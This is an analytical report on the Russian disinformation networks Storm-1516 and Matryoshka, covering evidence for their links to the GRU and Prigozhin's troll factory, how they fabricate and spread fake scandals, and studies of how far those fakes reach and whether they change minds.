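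These accounts may describe different parts of one arrangement. A digital trail can show whose systems an operation used, and the chats show who approved its projects and funding. Cristo writes that both the Russian state and its intelligence services give the SDA tasks. Serbian courts also blamed Russian intelligence in their verdicts on the pigs' heads, although the planning file came from a leak about the SDA and the Presidential Administration. The evidence for the administration's role in the SDA's daily work is stronger than the evidence for the intelligence services' role, because it includes conversations between the people involved.

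DW reports a finding that could point to the GRU for Matryoshka too. The Gnida Project, a group that investigates Russian disinformation, found technical links between Storm-1516, which DW says the GRU controls, and fake media campaigns similar to Matryoshka's. However, those campaigns may not have been Matryoshka's own.

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of state responsibility that the scholar Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. Its ten stages range from prohibiting an operation and helping to stop it, through ignoring, encouraging, shaping or coordinating it, to ordering it or carrying it out with the state's own staff. If the SDA runs Matryoshka on the same terms as its other projects, the state probably orders the work. Without that link, the public evidence comfortably supports only the claim that the state encourages it. The network serves Russian policy, and Russian news outlets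 cite its fakes as if they were Western reports.

No Russian comment on the Read video appears to be public. The SDA did not respond to The New York Times about the Bluesky hijackings. Laine and colleagues got no reply from the company, the Presidential Administration or Zakharova to their questions about the leak.

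## Storm-1516 and the veterans of the troll factory

Storm-1516 has ties to the troll factory that Yevgeny Prigozhin created. It has shared promoters, accounts and occasionally whole operations with organisations he founded. The evidence that his former employees run it is weaker, and French officials now say that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, controls it.

### The troll factory and Wagner

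Prigozhin, a Russian businessman, set up the troll factory in 2013. Its staff used fake social media accounts to influence politics abroad, especially in the United States. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* describes the factory's operations against Americans from 2014 to 2017. The US Senate's intelligence committee requested the report, which draws on posts that Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had handed over.

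The troll factory also tried to influence the US elections of 2018 and 2020, according to *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain Traction* (2024), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD. In 2018 it launched a website where it boasted that it controlled how Americans' votes were counted. FDD regards the boast as an influence operation in itself, because anyone who believed it would have lost trust in the election.

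Wagner was a private army. DFRLab's *Yevgeny Prigozhin* (2023) describes how Prigozhin offered Russian convicts a pardon if they survived six months of fighting in Ukraine, and how Wagner's soldiers tried to encircle the city of Bakhmut. A veteran of the troll factory, by contrast, is a former propagandist, usually with no connection to the fighting. The two organisations overlapped a little. Leaked Wagner files mention payments to Radiostydoba, a Telegram channel that later carried Storm-1516's stories to Russian speakers.

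### What survived Prigozhin

Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August 2023, two months after leading Wagner in a mutiny. Some of his propaganda organisations kept operating after his death, and some of his staff found similar work elsewhere.

The most important survivor is the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which he founded in 2021, supposedly to document human rights abuses in the West. Its head is Mira Terada, a Russian who spent two years in an American prison for money laundering. In 2024 the Foundation published invented stories about Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, including a claim that her campaign profited from the burial of Ukrainian soldiers. FDD found that the Foundation's website had received fewer than 4,500 visits from the United States in three months. Two of Terada's posts on X had more than 600,000 views between them.

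Former employees of Patriot Media, Prigozhin's news group, help lead Rybar, a propaganda business that presents itself as a grassroots military blog, according to Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024). Recorded Future (2024) noticed that a few of the troll factory's old social media accounts became active again before that year's US election. The Gnida Project's *Disinformation updates* reports that Alexander Malkevich, who had taken part in the troll factory's activities, was in Georgia around the time of its October 2024 parliamentary election.

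People and accounts had scattered so widely that finding a former troll in a new operation wouldn't prove the troll factory had continued under another name. The Russian state had also reorganised this work. In April 2024 Microsoft described Russian influence campaigns as increasingly centralised under the Presidential Administration, whereas in 2016 they had relied mainly on the intelligence services and the troll factory.

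### Clemson's evidence

Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, a research centre that studies online deception, first identified the campaign in December 2023, and Microsoft later named it Storm-1516. In *Writers of the Storm* (October 2024), Warren, Linvill and colleagues investigated who was responsible. They concluded that Storm-1516 was "tightly connected" to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and that coincidence or shared aims could not explain how similarly the two behaved.

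Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes* (2024) describes some of the evidence. Both groups invented local news outlets and hired actors from the West African diaspora to play Black Americans, and many of the same accounts spread their stories. The researchers believed that Storm-1516 and the Foundation belonged to "a common structure", with the Foundation and a sister organisation, the BRICS Journalist Association, maintaining a distribution network for everyone's material.

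Some of these similarities are stronger evidence of a link than others. Fake local news sites are common, and FDD found an Iranian network running them for American readers in the same year. Hiring West African actors for the same unusual role is much harder to explain as coincidence. The shared distribution network is stronger evidence still, but it could have a commercial explanation, because a promoter can work for several clients.

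The Gnida Project found in *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience* that accounts on X that promote Storm-1516's content had also promoted videos advertising Russian attack drones in January, March and May 2026. The videos belonged to a brand linked to Alabuga, a sanctioned drone manufacturer. At other times the accounts carried material from Rybar and the state arms company Rostec. The investigators weren't sure whether somebody coordinated this centrally or one of the network's operators was taking outside work. They still regard Storm-1516 as "almost certainly" an offshoot of the troll factory.

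The 52 stories that Defense One attributes to the Foundation were probably the work of Storm-1516, or of both groups. They date from August 2023 to October 2024, and one accused Olena Zelenska, the Ukrainian president's wife, of misusing Western aid. VIGINUM lists 58 operations by Storm-1516 in those months, including one that accused Zelenska of spending $1.1 million at Cartier in New York.

### How much further the French evidence goes

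In 2025 VIGINUM examined 77 Storm-1516 operations from the period up to early March of that year. It found evidence of cooperation with the troll factory that was stronger than a shared set of promoters.

On 20 October 2023, someone registered a website that claimed to recruit French volunteers for Azov, a Ukrainian military unit. VIGINUM attributes the site to the troll factory with high confidence. Ten days later, Storm-1516 drew attention to the site by publishing a video in which an Algerian man supposedly described joining Azov. That December, Storm-1516 also promoted a fake Ukrainian website about gender transition within days of its registration. In both cases, troll factory accounts then helped spread Storm-1516's material. Storm-1516 probably could not have prepared suitable material for two obscure new websites so quickly without being in touch with the people who made them.

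VIGINUM also found that at least 17 of the news outlets Storm-1516 had used, many of them African, had previously published material for the troll factory. Two troll factory accounts on X had been the first to publish Storm-1516 stories. Because the troll factory controlled these accounts itself, their role is harder to explain as a commercial arrangement than that of a hired influencer.

Microsoft had gone further in 2024, describing Storm-1516 as an offshoot of the troll factory, possibly run from St Petersburg by the factory's "veterans". VIGINUM could not confirm all of this. The woman who played a Cartier employee in the Zelenska video was a student who had lived in St Petersburg, which fits Microsoft's account but is weak evidence of where her employers work.

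The dates also complicate the idea that Storm-1516 replaced the troll factory after Prigozhin's death. The first operation on VIGINUM's list, a story about a villa in Egypt that Zelensky's mother-in-law had supposedly bought, dates from 20 August 2023, three days before the plane crash that killed Prigozhin. The upheaval in his media businesses after the June mutiny could have led to Storm-1516 instead.

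The close working relationship is well established. The most natural explanation is that Storm-1516 grew out of the troll factory, especially as the two groups share so many habits. But the evidence does not include a staff list, or even one named employee who moved from the troll factory to Storm-1516.

### John Mark Dougan and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise

John Mark Dougan, the best-known person connected to Storm-1516, has not been shown to have belonged to the troll factory. He is a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016. He built CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that use AI to rewrite articles from real outlets. VIGINUM had linked at least 293 sites to the network by March 2025, and Dougan had registered 84 of them on a single day in May 2024. The rewritten articles made a site look like a working newspaper, so an invented scandal could appear among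 ordinary news.

Dougan worked with the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank that the ultranationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin founded in the early 2000s. The US Treasury sanctioned the centre and its director, Valery Korovin, on 31 December 2024, accusing them of directing and subsidising deepfakes and false stories about candidates in that year's presidential election. According to the Treasury, a GRU unit supplied money and guidance for an AI server and a network of about 100 websites.

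Having their own server would have made them less dependent on Western hosting companies, which had blocked several of Dougan's sites around the beginning of 2024, according to documents that *The Washington Post* obtained from a European intelligence service. The documents also named Yury Khoroshenky, an officer of the GRU's Unit 29155, as the person who had financed and coordinated the operation. Investigators have tied that unit to sabotage and attempted assassinations. Khoroshenky allegedly began sending Dougan money in April 2022, more than a year before Storm-1516's first known story.

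VIGINUM couldn't confirm that Khoroshenky or his unit directed Storm-1516, but it did find signs that the documents had identified him correctly. The programme for a Moscow conference in October 2022 listed Dougan, Korovin and a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshevsky, whom it described as the centre's deputy director. Leaked personal data gave the GRU's headquarters as the address of a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshenky. The first names and patronymics are identical and the surnames similar, which suggests that one man used both names. This supports the claim that a GRU officer worked at the centre.

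French officials have since become more definite about the GRU's role. The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) reported in April that VIGINUM described Storm-1516 as a GRU campaign. In August the French government's security secretariat told Raphaël Glucksmann, a likely presidential candidate, that the GRU "directly" controlled the group that had attacked him. Il Foglio's *Russian intelligence has its sights set on the French elections* (2026) and European Pravda's *How Kremlin is trying to influence the French elections* (2026) both give his account. The government may have intelligence it can't publish, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

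Dougan's importance may have declined. The Gnida Project considers him a key contractor from late 2023 to late 2024, but found no clear evidence that he ran the operation's websites after that. It did recognise his voice narrating one of the videos. The EU sanctioned him in December 2025, and Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) still count his work as part of Storm-1516 in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*. When they asked him about it, he replied, "Storm? Never heard of it." He denies any links to the Russian government.

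GRU control is compatible with the link to the troll factory. The GRU could have paid for an operation that employed Prigozhin's former staff and used their contacts, with Dougan supplying the websites. VIGINUM says the exact division of labour is uncertain.

### What the leaked chats add

The files leaked from the SDA in 2026 also contain material about Storm-1516, which suggests that the Presidential Administration followed its work closely. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, the Gnida Project examined chats between Sofia Zakharova, the official who oversaw the SDA's funding, and an unidentified user called "Edward Bernays", after a pioneer of public relations.

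Zakharova shared reports on two campaigns with Bernays. One campaign claimed that the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, owned a mansion in Marseille, and the other accused Zelensky of corruption. The Gnida Project had already attributed both campaigns to Storm-1516, and Storm-1516's team certainly wrote the reports. According to the reports, between 17 and 19 "counterparties" generated millions of views. This business term for the people who spread the claims fits the other evidence that Storm-1516 pays its promoters.

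Bernays also sent a plan to embarrass Norway over an international conference on internet governance that Russia had hoped to host. The plan proposed stories about illegal migration and a shortage of accommodation. Storm-1516 attacked the conference in June 2025, but with a story about pollution in a nearby river. This makes the match between the plan and the attack less exact, though planners often propose ideas that nobody uses.

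The Gnida Project thinks Bernays was very likely connected to the GRU, because the two also discussed sabotage in Europe that resembled known GRU operations. This is an inference about an anonymous person. The chats are better evidence that Zakharova knew about Storm-1516's campaigns and received reports on them than that she ordered them.

### How an invented scandal spreads

Storm-1516's operators start with an accusation that fits an existing debate. In 14 of the 77 operations that VIGINUM examined, they claimed that Zelensky or people close to him had bought luxuries, including two yachts, a casino in Cyprus and a car that had belonged to Adolf Hitler. These stories exploit a real debate about whether Ukraine spends Western aid properly.

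The operators then create a witness or documents to support the accusation. They probably used amateur actors in more than half of the 77 operations. In November 2025 a man calling himself James Okafor claimed on video that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had injured him with a private plane at Lydd airport in England. Huet and colleagues contacted the airport, where a manager said that no such accident had happened and that nobody of that name had ever worked there.

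In the early operations, the supposed witness often posted the video from a new YouTube or X account. The operators then frequently paid a news site in Africa or the Middle East to run an article about it, which gave later posts an apparently independent source to cite. *The South African*, a news site, admitted receiving about €620 through an intermediary to publish a false story about Kenyan workers moving to Germany. Since 2025 the operators have usually made a separate throwaway website for each story, according to the Gnida Project. Huet and colleagues add that many of these sites have copied the name and logo of a real news outlet since July 2025.

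Influencers then bring the story to a larger audience. The owner of one American X account, AlphaFox78, admitted taking $100 to post a fake video of Haitian immigrants voting illegally. The money came from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist living in Russia's consulate in Sydney. Once enough of these accounts have posted a story, people who don't know where it came from begin to share it. Some members of the US Congress repeated the claim about Zelensky's yachts.

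### The false Epstein emails, step by step

The February 2026 story linking Macron to Jeffrey Epstein followed this pattern closely.

The US Department of Justice had recently released a large number of Epstein files, so readers expected new names to emerge. The operators claimed that the release included emails from May 2017 between Epstein and Jean-Luc Brunel, a French modelling agent. According to these supposed emails, Macron often visited Epstein's Paris home and liked young boys.

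This time the operators used forged emails instead of a witness on camera, and added a photograph of Victor Cousin, the *Le Parisien* reporter whose name they had stolen. Huet and colleagues found hundreds of genuine emails between Epstein and Brunel in the release, none of which mentioned Macron. The size of the release helped the forgers, because few readers would search it themselves.

The fake France-Soir site used a newly registered address, France-Soir.net, while the real one uses FranceSoir.fr. The real site has often published false or misleading material itself, so its readers might have been less surprised by the accusation than readers of *Le Monde* would have been.

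Accounts on X spread the article, and VIGINUM thought these accounts were very probably paid. NewsGuard contacted Cousin at 1.22am on 5 February to ask whether someone had stolen his identity. The fake site went offline later that day, but The Economist reports that the story had already received more than a million views.

By 27 February, Huet and colleagues had counted 38,000 posts on X with 20.4 million views. The two totals are compatible if most of the views came after the site closed, or if NewsGuard included posts that the earlier count left out. The figures don't separate people who believed the story from paid accounts, bots and sceptics. The French foreign ministry considered the story serious enough to rebut on X through French Response, an account it had created to answer foreign disinformation.

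Closing the website did little to stop the story, because people were already sharing posts and screenshots.

### AI voices and the 2027 presidential election

AI played a larger role in the campaign against Glucksmann that summer. On 24 July, Storm-1516 had spread false claims about the health of Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister. This was its first direct attack on a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, according to IES (2026), a research institute in Lublin, Poland. A little over a week later, a site imitating the French news outlet Blast published a story about Glucksmann that relied on invented documents and AI-generated voices, where earlier operations had used an actor or a forged email.

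According to VIGINUM, Storm-1516 was using AI-generated voices and images by February 2024. AI allowed the operators to impersonate real people instead of using actors with hidden faces. In October 2024 they published a video in which Matthew Metro, a former pupil at a school where the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz had taught, seemed to accuse Walz of sexual assault. Metro is a real person, but the operators had probably generated his likeness, perhaps from photographs he had posted online.

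The trend hasn't been steady. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) reported that many groups had tried AI and then returned to simple edits and stolen logos, which worked just as well. By early 2026, Huet and colleagues described invented AI characters as a normal part of Storm-1516's method. No published count shows what share of the group's stories uses AI, and it still relies heavily on forged documents and stolen bylines.

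### The turn towards France and Germany

Huet and colleagues found that Storm-1516 spread 30 false claims about France or Germany in 2025, compared with 12 in 2024. Seventeen of the 30 were about France, 12 about Germany and one about both. Claims about the United States fell from 11 to one. Another four claims about France and Germany followed in the first two months of 2026. The 34 claims since January 2025 had a combined 274 million views on X.

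NewsGuard connects this change to military aid, as it did in its earlier analysis of the attacks on Macron. American aid to Ukraine fell by 99% in 2025, while European military aid rose to 67% above its average for the previous three years. Germany became the largest military donor. The Merz airport story appeared two days before the German parliament approved a budget with more money for Ukraine.

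Elections would have caused some of the change anyway, because the United States chose a president in 2024 and Germany held a federal election in February 2025. But claims about France and Germany rose from 12 in the first half of 2025 to 18 in the second, after the German election. That favours the explanation based on aid, at least in part.

Besides France and Germany, Storm-1516's new targets included Armenia. Its recent campaigns there, ahead of the 2026 parliamentary election, were more extensive than those against any other country, according to an ISD estimate in DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). Storm-1516 seems to shift its focus to countries where a vote or decision matters to Moscow, while continuing to attack Ukraine.

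### Storm-1516 and Matryoshka compared

Matryoshka began focusing more on France and Germany at the same time. Huet and colleagues counted 57 of its videos about the two countries in the first two months of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025. The Read video appeared during this increase.

In September 2024 Microsoft observed Storm-1516, Matryoshka and Doppelgänger turning against Kamala Harris at about the same time. Although they shared a target, Microsoft tracked them as three separate groups, and it thought the timing reflected instructions from the top of the Kremlin.

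Clemson's research may have added to the confusion, because its Media Forensics Hub has studied both networks. The Hub's *Creative Inquiry* page lists *Writers of the Storm*, which covers Storm-1516, alongside the later report on Matryoshka's fake Bluesky accounts. Only *Writers of the Storm* makes the connection to Prigozhin's Foundation. The summary of the Matryoshka report mentions neither him nor the troll factory.

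| | Storm-1516 | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The GRU, according to French officials; Dougan and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise have worked on it | Unconfirmed; several researchers name the Social Design Agency |
| Material | Invented scandals with forged documents and staged or AI-made witnesses | Short videos that imitate news outlets or clone the voices of real people |
| Route to an audience | A throwaway website, then paid influencers on X | Telegram, then X accounts that press journalists to check the fake |
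| Evidence of troll factory descent | Good evidence of joint operations and shared accounts; no public proof that the staff are the same | None known |

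## How many people the videos reach and whether they change minds

Most Matryoshka videos reach few real people. Storm-1516's invented scandals spread much further, and for about a week they can make up a noticeable share of X posts about Ukraine's president. This reach isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. Few researchers have tested whether Russian social media campaigns change beliefs or votes, and the two tests that Clemson University's researchers cite found no change.

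News reports often confuse four different measurements. Recorded views are the number a platform displays under a post, which includes views by bots and repeat views by the same person. Real viewers are the individual people who saw the post, and outsiders can usually only estimate their number. Share of discussion is the proportion of posts about a subject that mention a particular story. Changed beliefs or votes are the hardest to measure, because researchers have to work out what people would have thought or done without the story.

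A widely viewed or discussed video doesn't necessarily persuade people or change how they vote. A network can buy views, people can spend days mocking a story that nobody believes, and someone can believe a story without voting differently. CREST, a British research centre that studies security threats, similarly distinguishes between the effort behind an operation, people's exposure to it and its effect on them. It calls figures for reach and engagement, which marketers devised for their own purposes, "highly limited and likely misleading", and warns that governments relying on them could overestimate or underestimate the threat.

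The best measurement of discussion is in *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), the Clemson study of Storm-1516 that the BBC saw before publication. The study cites the two earlier studies of beliefs and votes, which looked at the troll factory's posts on Twitter (now X).

| Evidence | What the researchers measured | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ISD on Matryoshka | Recorded views, and signs of whether real people were behind them | Whether viewers believed the fakes |
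| NewsGuard on Storm-1516 | Recorded views and number of posts | How many viewers were real, and what they believed |
| Warren and colleagues on Storm-1516 | Share of X posts and Google searches about Zelensky | How many people saw or believed the stories |
| Two studies of the troll factory | Attitudes and behaviour of people exposed to its posts | Effects on people who heard the claims second-hand |

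### One success among 135 items

Of the 135 Matryoshka items that ISD reviewed from early 2025, one reached a large audience. This video falsely claimed that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. A well-known conspiracy account shared it, as did other prominent accounts with no connection to the network, and it gained more than 4.2 million views even though fact-checkers debunked it (ISD, 2025).

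The accounts that shared the video had real followers, so its views came from more people than usual. Even so, the 4.2 million views could have come from far fewer than 4.2 million people, and the view count doesn't measure how many watched to the end.

ISD thinks many of the network's claims fail because they are too extreme. Few people take an invented assassination plot seriously, but a made-up quotation in which a European politician criticises Donald Trump is harder to dismiss. The USAID claim was fairly tame by comparison, and it appeared while the Trump administration was dismantling the agency, so people were already arguing about how it spent its money. One success is not enough to show whether the claim's tameness or its timing mattered more, and the video might not have spread if the conspiracy account had ignored it.

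Later samples contained nothing comparable. In the second quarter of 2025, ISD looked at roughly 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok and saw no notable organic engagement with the posts that were still online. Platforms had already removed most of the other posts, so ISD could have missed some organic engagement. In the 2026 German campaign, ISD again found that engagement was largely artificial and that the posts seemed to have little direct reach unless journalists or other outsiders spread them.

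Joseph Bodnar of ISD told *The Washington Post*, in an article by Oremus and Jiménez, that the network achieves its goal even if only one video in a hundred catches on. A success rate of one in 135 is close to his figure. It would produce a hit roughly every two months at the rate of about 65 items a month that CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted.

The quiet German campaign doesn't refute him, because an operation that relies on rare successes is likely to have long runs of failures. If each of the campaign's 269 posts had a one-in-135 chance of reaching a wide audience, there would be a 14% chance that none did. This is only a rough guide, because several posts can carry the same video and one success may help the others.

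The weaker part of Bodnar's argument is that attention achieves the goal. Attention is enough to get a false claim into circulation or impress whoever pays for the work, but 4.2 million views are only a first step towards reducing support for Ukraine. The success rate is also a poor guide to how any single video performed. Nobody has published a view count for the fake of Alan Read, and most fakes of this kind get very little genuine attention.

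### How Clemson arrived at 7.5%

Warren and colleagues studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516 released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought something extravagant, such as a villa in Egypt or a Bugatti sports car.

The stories were easy to study because they contained unusual words. Warren and Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that nobody had been mentioning Cartier in connection with Zelensky before the false story about his wife's jewellery. After it appeared, people could hardly discuss it without using the word. This let the researchers use a commercial monitoring tool instead of collecting and reading millions of posts. They counted how many posts on X mentioned either of the Zelenskys, and how many of those also contained a story's keywords.

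They then compared the share in the week after each story's release with the share in the previous four weeks. Before release, the keywords appeared in fewer than 0.1% of posts about the couple. The average rose to 7.5% in the first week, fell to about 1% in the second, and was indistinguishable from the starting level by the fourth.

A story made up roughly 7.5% of the discussion on average across 11 results, though the BBC reported that this happened "each time". The share rose for every story, and for several it jumped to 5%, 10% or 20%.

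If people wrote 100,000 posts about Zelensky in a week, at the average rate 7,500 would contain the story's keywords. A week later, about 1,000 of another 100,000 posts would contain them.

The real numbers were usually larger. X had about 75,000 posts a day about the Zelenskys, or 525,000 a week, and 7.5% of that is roughly 39,000. But the daily total ranged from about 15,000 to 570,000, depending on the news. Relatively few posts can make up a large share in a quiet week, but the same number would be a tiny share during one of Zelensky's visits to Washington.

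The percentage also measures what people wrote, not what they read. A post that a million people saw counts the same as one that nobody saw, and someone who posts 20 times counts 20 times.

### Whether debunking posts count

Posts that debunked a story count towards the 7.5%, because the keywords match any post about it, including those from fact-checkers, people making jokes and people asking whether it was true.

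Warren and colleagues used a second measurement to check whether such posts explained the increase. They had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sort a random sample of 40,000 posts about the Zelenskys into three groups: posts that alleged or implied corruption, posts that debunked such claims, and unrelated posts. The share in the first group rose from about 10% before a story's release to 17% in the first week after it, then fell back. If debunking had dominated the discussion, or the new story had only replaced older accusations, this share should have stayed about the same.

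Two research assistants labelled 299 of the posts by hand, and the model's labels matched their final labels 73% of the time. When the model labelled a post as an accusation, it was right 87% of the time, but it missed 42% of the accusations that the assistants found. It processed only the text of each post, without pictures, links or the rest of the conversation, so it could have labelled a sarcastic joke about Zelensky's new Bugatti as a real accusation. Such jokes would be most common just after a story's release, which could exaggerate the increase.

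Over the full 18 months, 10.3% of the sampled posts supported the idea that Zelensky was corrupt and 0.3% debunked it. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that fact-checking is a weak defence, since fact-checkers had responded to nearly every story, often quickly. But the figures don't measure how many people read the debunks, or how much further the stories would have spread without them.

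### How far the finding can be stretched

Google searches provide some evidence that real people were paying attention. Searches that combined Zelensky's name with a story's keywords rose from almost nothing to more than 5% of the search interest in him during the first week, and were still about 2.5% in the second. Some searchers were presumably checking whether the story was true, so the searches are better evidence of curiosity than of belief.

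Bots probably don't explain the result either. The increase was similar or larger when the researchers removed posts from the 20% of users with the fewest followers, who are more likely to be bots. VIGINUM had also seen no widespread use of bots to promote Storm-1516's stories.

The study had no comparison group, such as a similar politician whom Storm-1516 did not target. This hardly matters for the keyword results, because it is difficult to imagine why else thousands of people would suddenly mention Zelensky and Cartier together. It matters more for the general corruption measure, because some of the increase would have happened anyway if Storm-1516 released its stories when Ukrainian corruption was already in the news.

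The effect also looks smaller over a longer period. The 11 release weeks were only a seventh of the 78 weeks studied. Averaged over all 78, the extra accusations raised the share of posts about corruption by about one percentage point, from roughly 10% to 11%. Warren and colleagues describe this as a 10% increase, which is correct but easy to misread as 10 percentage points.

They suggest that if Storm-1516's other stories did equally well, the campaign could have influenced 7% to 10% of discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. That assumption is very uncertain, because the 11 stories were about a sixth of the campaign's known output, and the story about a president buying a Bugatti with aid money may be more entertaining to discuss than most of the others.

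None of this provides an estimate for the Read video. If people wrote 100,000 posts about Macron that week, 7.5% would mean 7,500 posts about a speech by a theatre professor, and there is no sign of that many. NewsGuard linked the video to Matryoshka, which depends heavily on bots and stolen accounts, whereas Storm-1516 pays influencers with large followings. Even 200 automated reposts would be only 0.2% of those 100,000 posts. The Clemson method also needs a word that people would use only when discussing the story. "Titanic" wouldn't work, because people often compare struggling governments to sinking ships.

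### From discussion to belief

Warren and colleagues argue that a campaign can succeed without persuading anyone. Politicians often judge what their supporters care about by what people discuss online. If Russian stories make corruption in Kyiv seem like a widespread concern, a politician might turn against aid even though few voters have changed their minds.

Some prominent politicians have repeated the stories. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the one about Zelensky's yachts while arguing against funding Ukraine. More recently, the US vice-president, JD Vance, repeated a Storm-1516 story, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

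These cases show that the stories reach powerful people, but they are weak evidence that the stories change minds. Greene had opposed aid to Ukraine long before the yacht story appeared, so the story gave her another argument for a position she already held. Warren and colleagues note that sympathy for Ukraine had fallen among Republican-leaning Americans but not Democrats, though they accept that it is hard to show whether the Russian stories contributed. Leading Republicans were criticising aid throughout this period, which seems a more likely cause.

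The studies that tested beliefs directly concern an older operation, run by the troll factory. One examined the political attitudes and behaviour of American Twitter users in late 2017, and the other examined attitudes and voting around the 2016 presidential election. Both compared people who had come across the troll factory's posts with similar people who hadn't, and neither found a change.

Warren and colleagues object that such comparisons can miss indirect effects. Someone who never saw the original post may hear the claim from a friend or a politician, so the supposedly unexposed group may include people who were exposed. The objection is serious for Storm-1516, whose stories spread well beyond the accounts that first post them. It is much less convincing for the average Matryoshka video, because if hardly any real people see or discuss a fake, there is very little second-hand exposure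 to miss.

The videos may also have effects that build up through repetition, which CREST distinguishes from sudden effects and considers especially hard to measure. Someone who sees dozens of stories about Ukrainian corruption over three years may become more suspicious of Kyiv even if no single story convinced them, and a study of one week's posts couldn't detect that change.

### "Persuasion at scale, for pennies"

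Chris Kremidas-Courtney, a defence and security analyst at the European Policy Centre, told the BBC that AI systems could now produce "persuasion at scale, for pennies". He called this a revolution in political influence.

He is right about the scale and roughly right about the cost, at least of making the videos. Matryoshka has increased its output by using free software. Finding an audience costs more, but the two Storm-1516 promoters who admitted taking money got only $100 and about €620.

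There is much less evidence that the videos change minds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fake changes the opinion of one real viewer in a thousand. Even if every view of the USAID video came from a different person, it would have changed 4,200 minds, probably spread over several countries. At the same rate, the Matryoshka graffiti picture that had only 720 views after eight days would probably have changed nobody's mind.

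It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the successes. Storm-1516 succeeded in 2023 and 2024 largely by paying influencers, and it often used amateur actors as witnesses. A more realistic voice might make a story more convincing, but it won't help much if nobody sees the video.

Listening experiments show that people often mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker, but they don't show whether the clone changes people's minds. A viewer can believe that Read is talking and still think he is wrong about Macron. Researchers could test this directly by showing one group the cloned professor, a second group the same speech by an anonymous narrator and a third group nothing, then asking everyone about Macron several days later. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the professor's identity adds to the speech's effect.

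VIGINUM's more modest view, that Matryoshka treats a large audience as secondary, fits the evidence on that network better than Kremidas-Courtney's view does. But Kremidas-Courtney was describing what the technology makes possible, and Matryoshka's poor results don't prove that a more careful operation would fail. VIGINUM's view of Matryoshka is also no reason for complacency about Storm-1516. NewsGuard reported 274 million views for 34 Storm-1516 stories, an average of about 8 million each, which is nearly twice as many as Matryoshka's one big success received in early 2025.

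### Harms that don't need an audience

A fake can hurt the person in it even if very few people watch. An academic might be harmed most if a student, a colleague or someone deciding whether to give them a grant sees it. ISD warns that academics could face threats or trouble at work after fakes in which they seem to praise terrorists, criticise vaccines or attack politicians. No such consequences for Read are publicly known. He told the BBC that the speech attributed to him was "utterly alien to me", though it was mild compared with some of the others.

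In August 2026, the network posted a fake in which the German actor Daniel Brühl appeared to threaten to shoot the chancellor, Friedrich Merz. In another, the model Heidi Klum appeared to wish that the leaders of several parties would die in a plane crash. Celebrities can deny having said such things to millions of followers, but a lecturer with a small audience has a harder time reaching the people who saw the fake, and may not know who they are.

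The videos can also harm the people they accuse. ISD found that one Matryoshka account had accused the same candidate from the left-wing party Die Linke of four different things within three weeks. Such accusations are easier to invent than to disprove. The German broadcaster ZDF had to contact the authorities, who confirmed that no proceedings connected with Matryoshka's claims were under way.

This imbalance can waste a lot of journalists' time. One post in the German campaign tagged 16 media organisations. If a journalist at each spent half an hour checking it, they would lose eight hours in total, even if none of them published anything. Many newsrooms now recognise the network's style and ignore it, so the time lost is probably less. But a newsroom that ignores everything that looks like Matryoshka could miss a genuine tip that arrives in a similar form.

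Fakes may also make people doubt genuine recordings. Oremus and Jiménez quote the argument that someone fooled by a video with a news outlet's logo will be more suspicious of the outlet's next video. ISD says police forces could struggle to issue warnings if people associate their logos with false information. The listening experiments support the general idea, since people who had heard convincing clones were more likely to label real voices as fake. No one has measured whether viewers now trust King's College London's videos less, but one obscure fake seems unlikely to have had that effect.

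Growing doubt also helps anyone caught on a real recording. A politician can claim that an embarrassing tape is AI-generated, and each well-publicised fake makes that claim more believable.

### Whether reporting on the fakes helps the network

In July 2025 ISD advised researchers and journalists to write about Matryoshka only when real people were engaging with its material, when the network changed its methods, or when a large dataset revealed patterns that could help platforms and users spot the fakes. ISD thought regular coverage outside these cases could make the network look more influential than it was, show its claims to new people and lower trust in information generally. It recommended disrupting campaigns with little reach instead of publicising them.

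CREST offers another reason for restraint. It thinks Russian operators probably keep investing in their campaigns because they believe the campaigns work, whether or not they do. The Social Design Agency collects debunks for its reports to the Kremlin, which suggests that news coverage could strengthen this belief.

The argument arose in France in August 2026, after fakes about three presidential candidates, Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal. *Ingérences russes* (2026), by the French broadcaster RTL, noted that the media had covered the fakes widely although very few internet users had seen them directly. Five days later, RTL asked in *Les ingérences russes s'invitent dans la campagne de 2027* (2026) whether the media should report on such fakes at all, since some people considered the publicity counterproductive.

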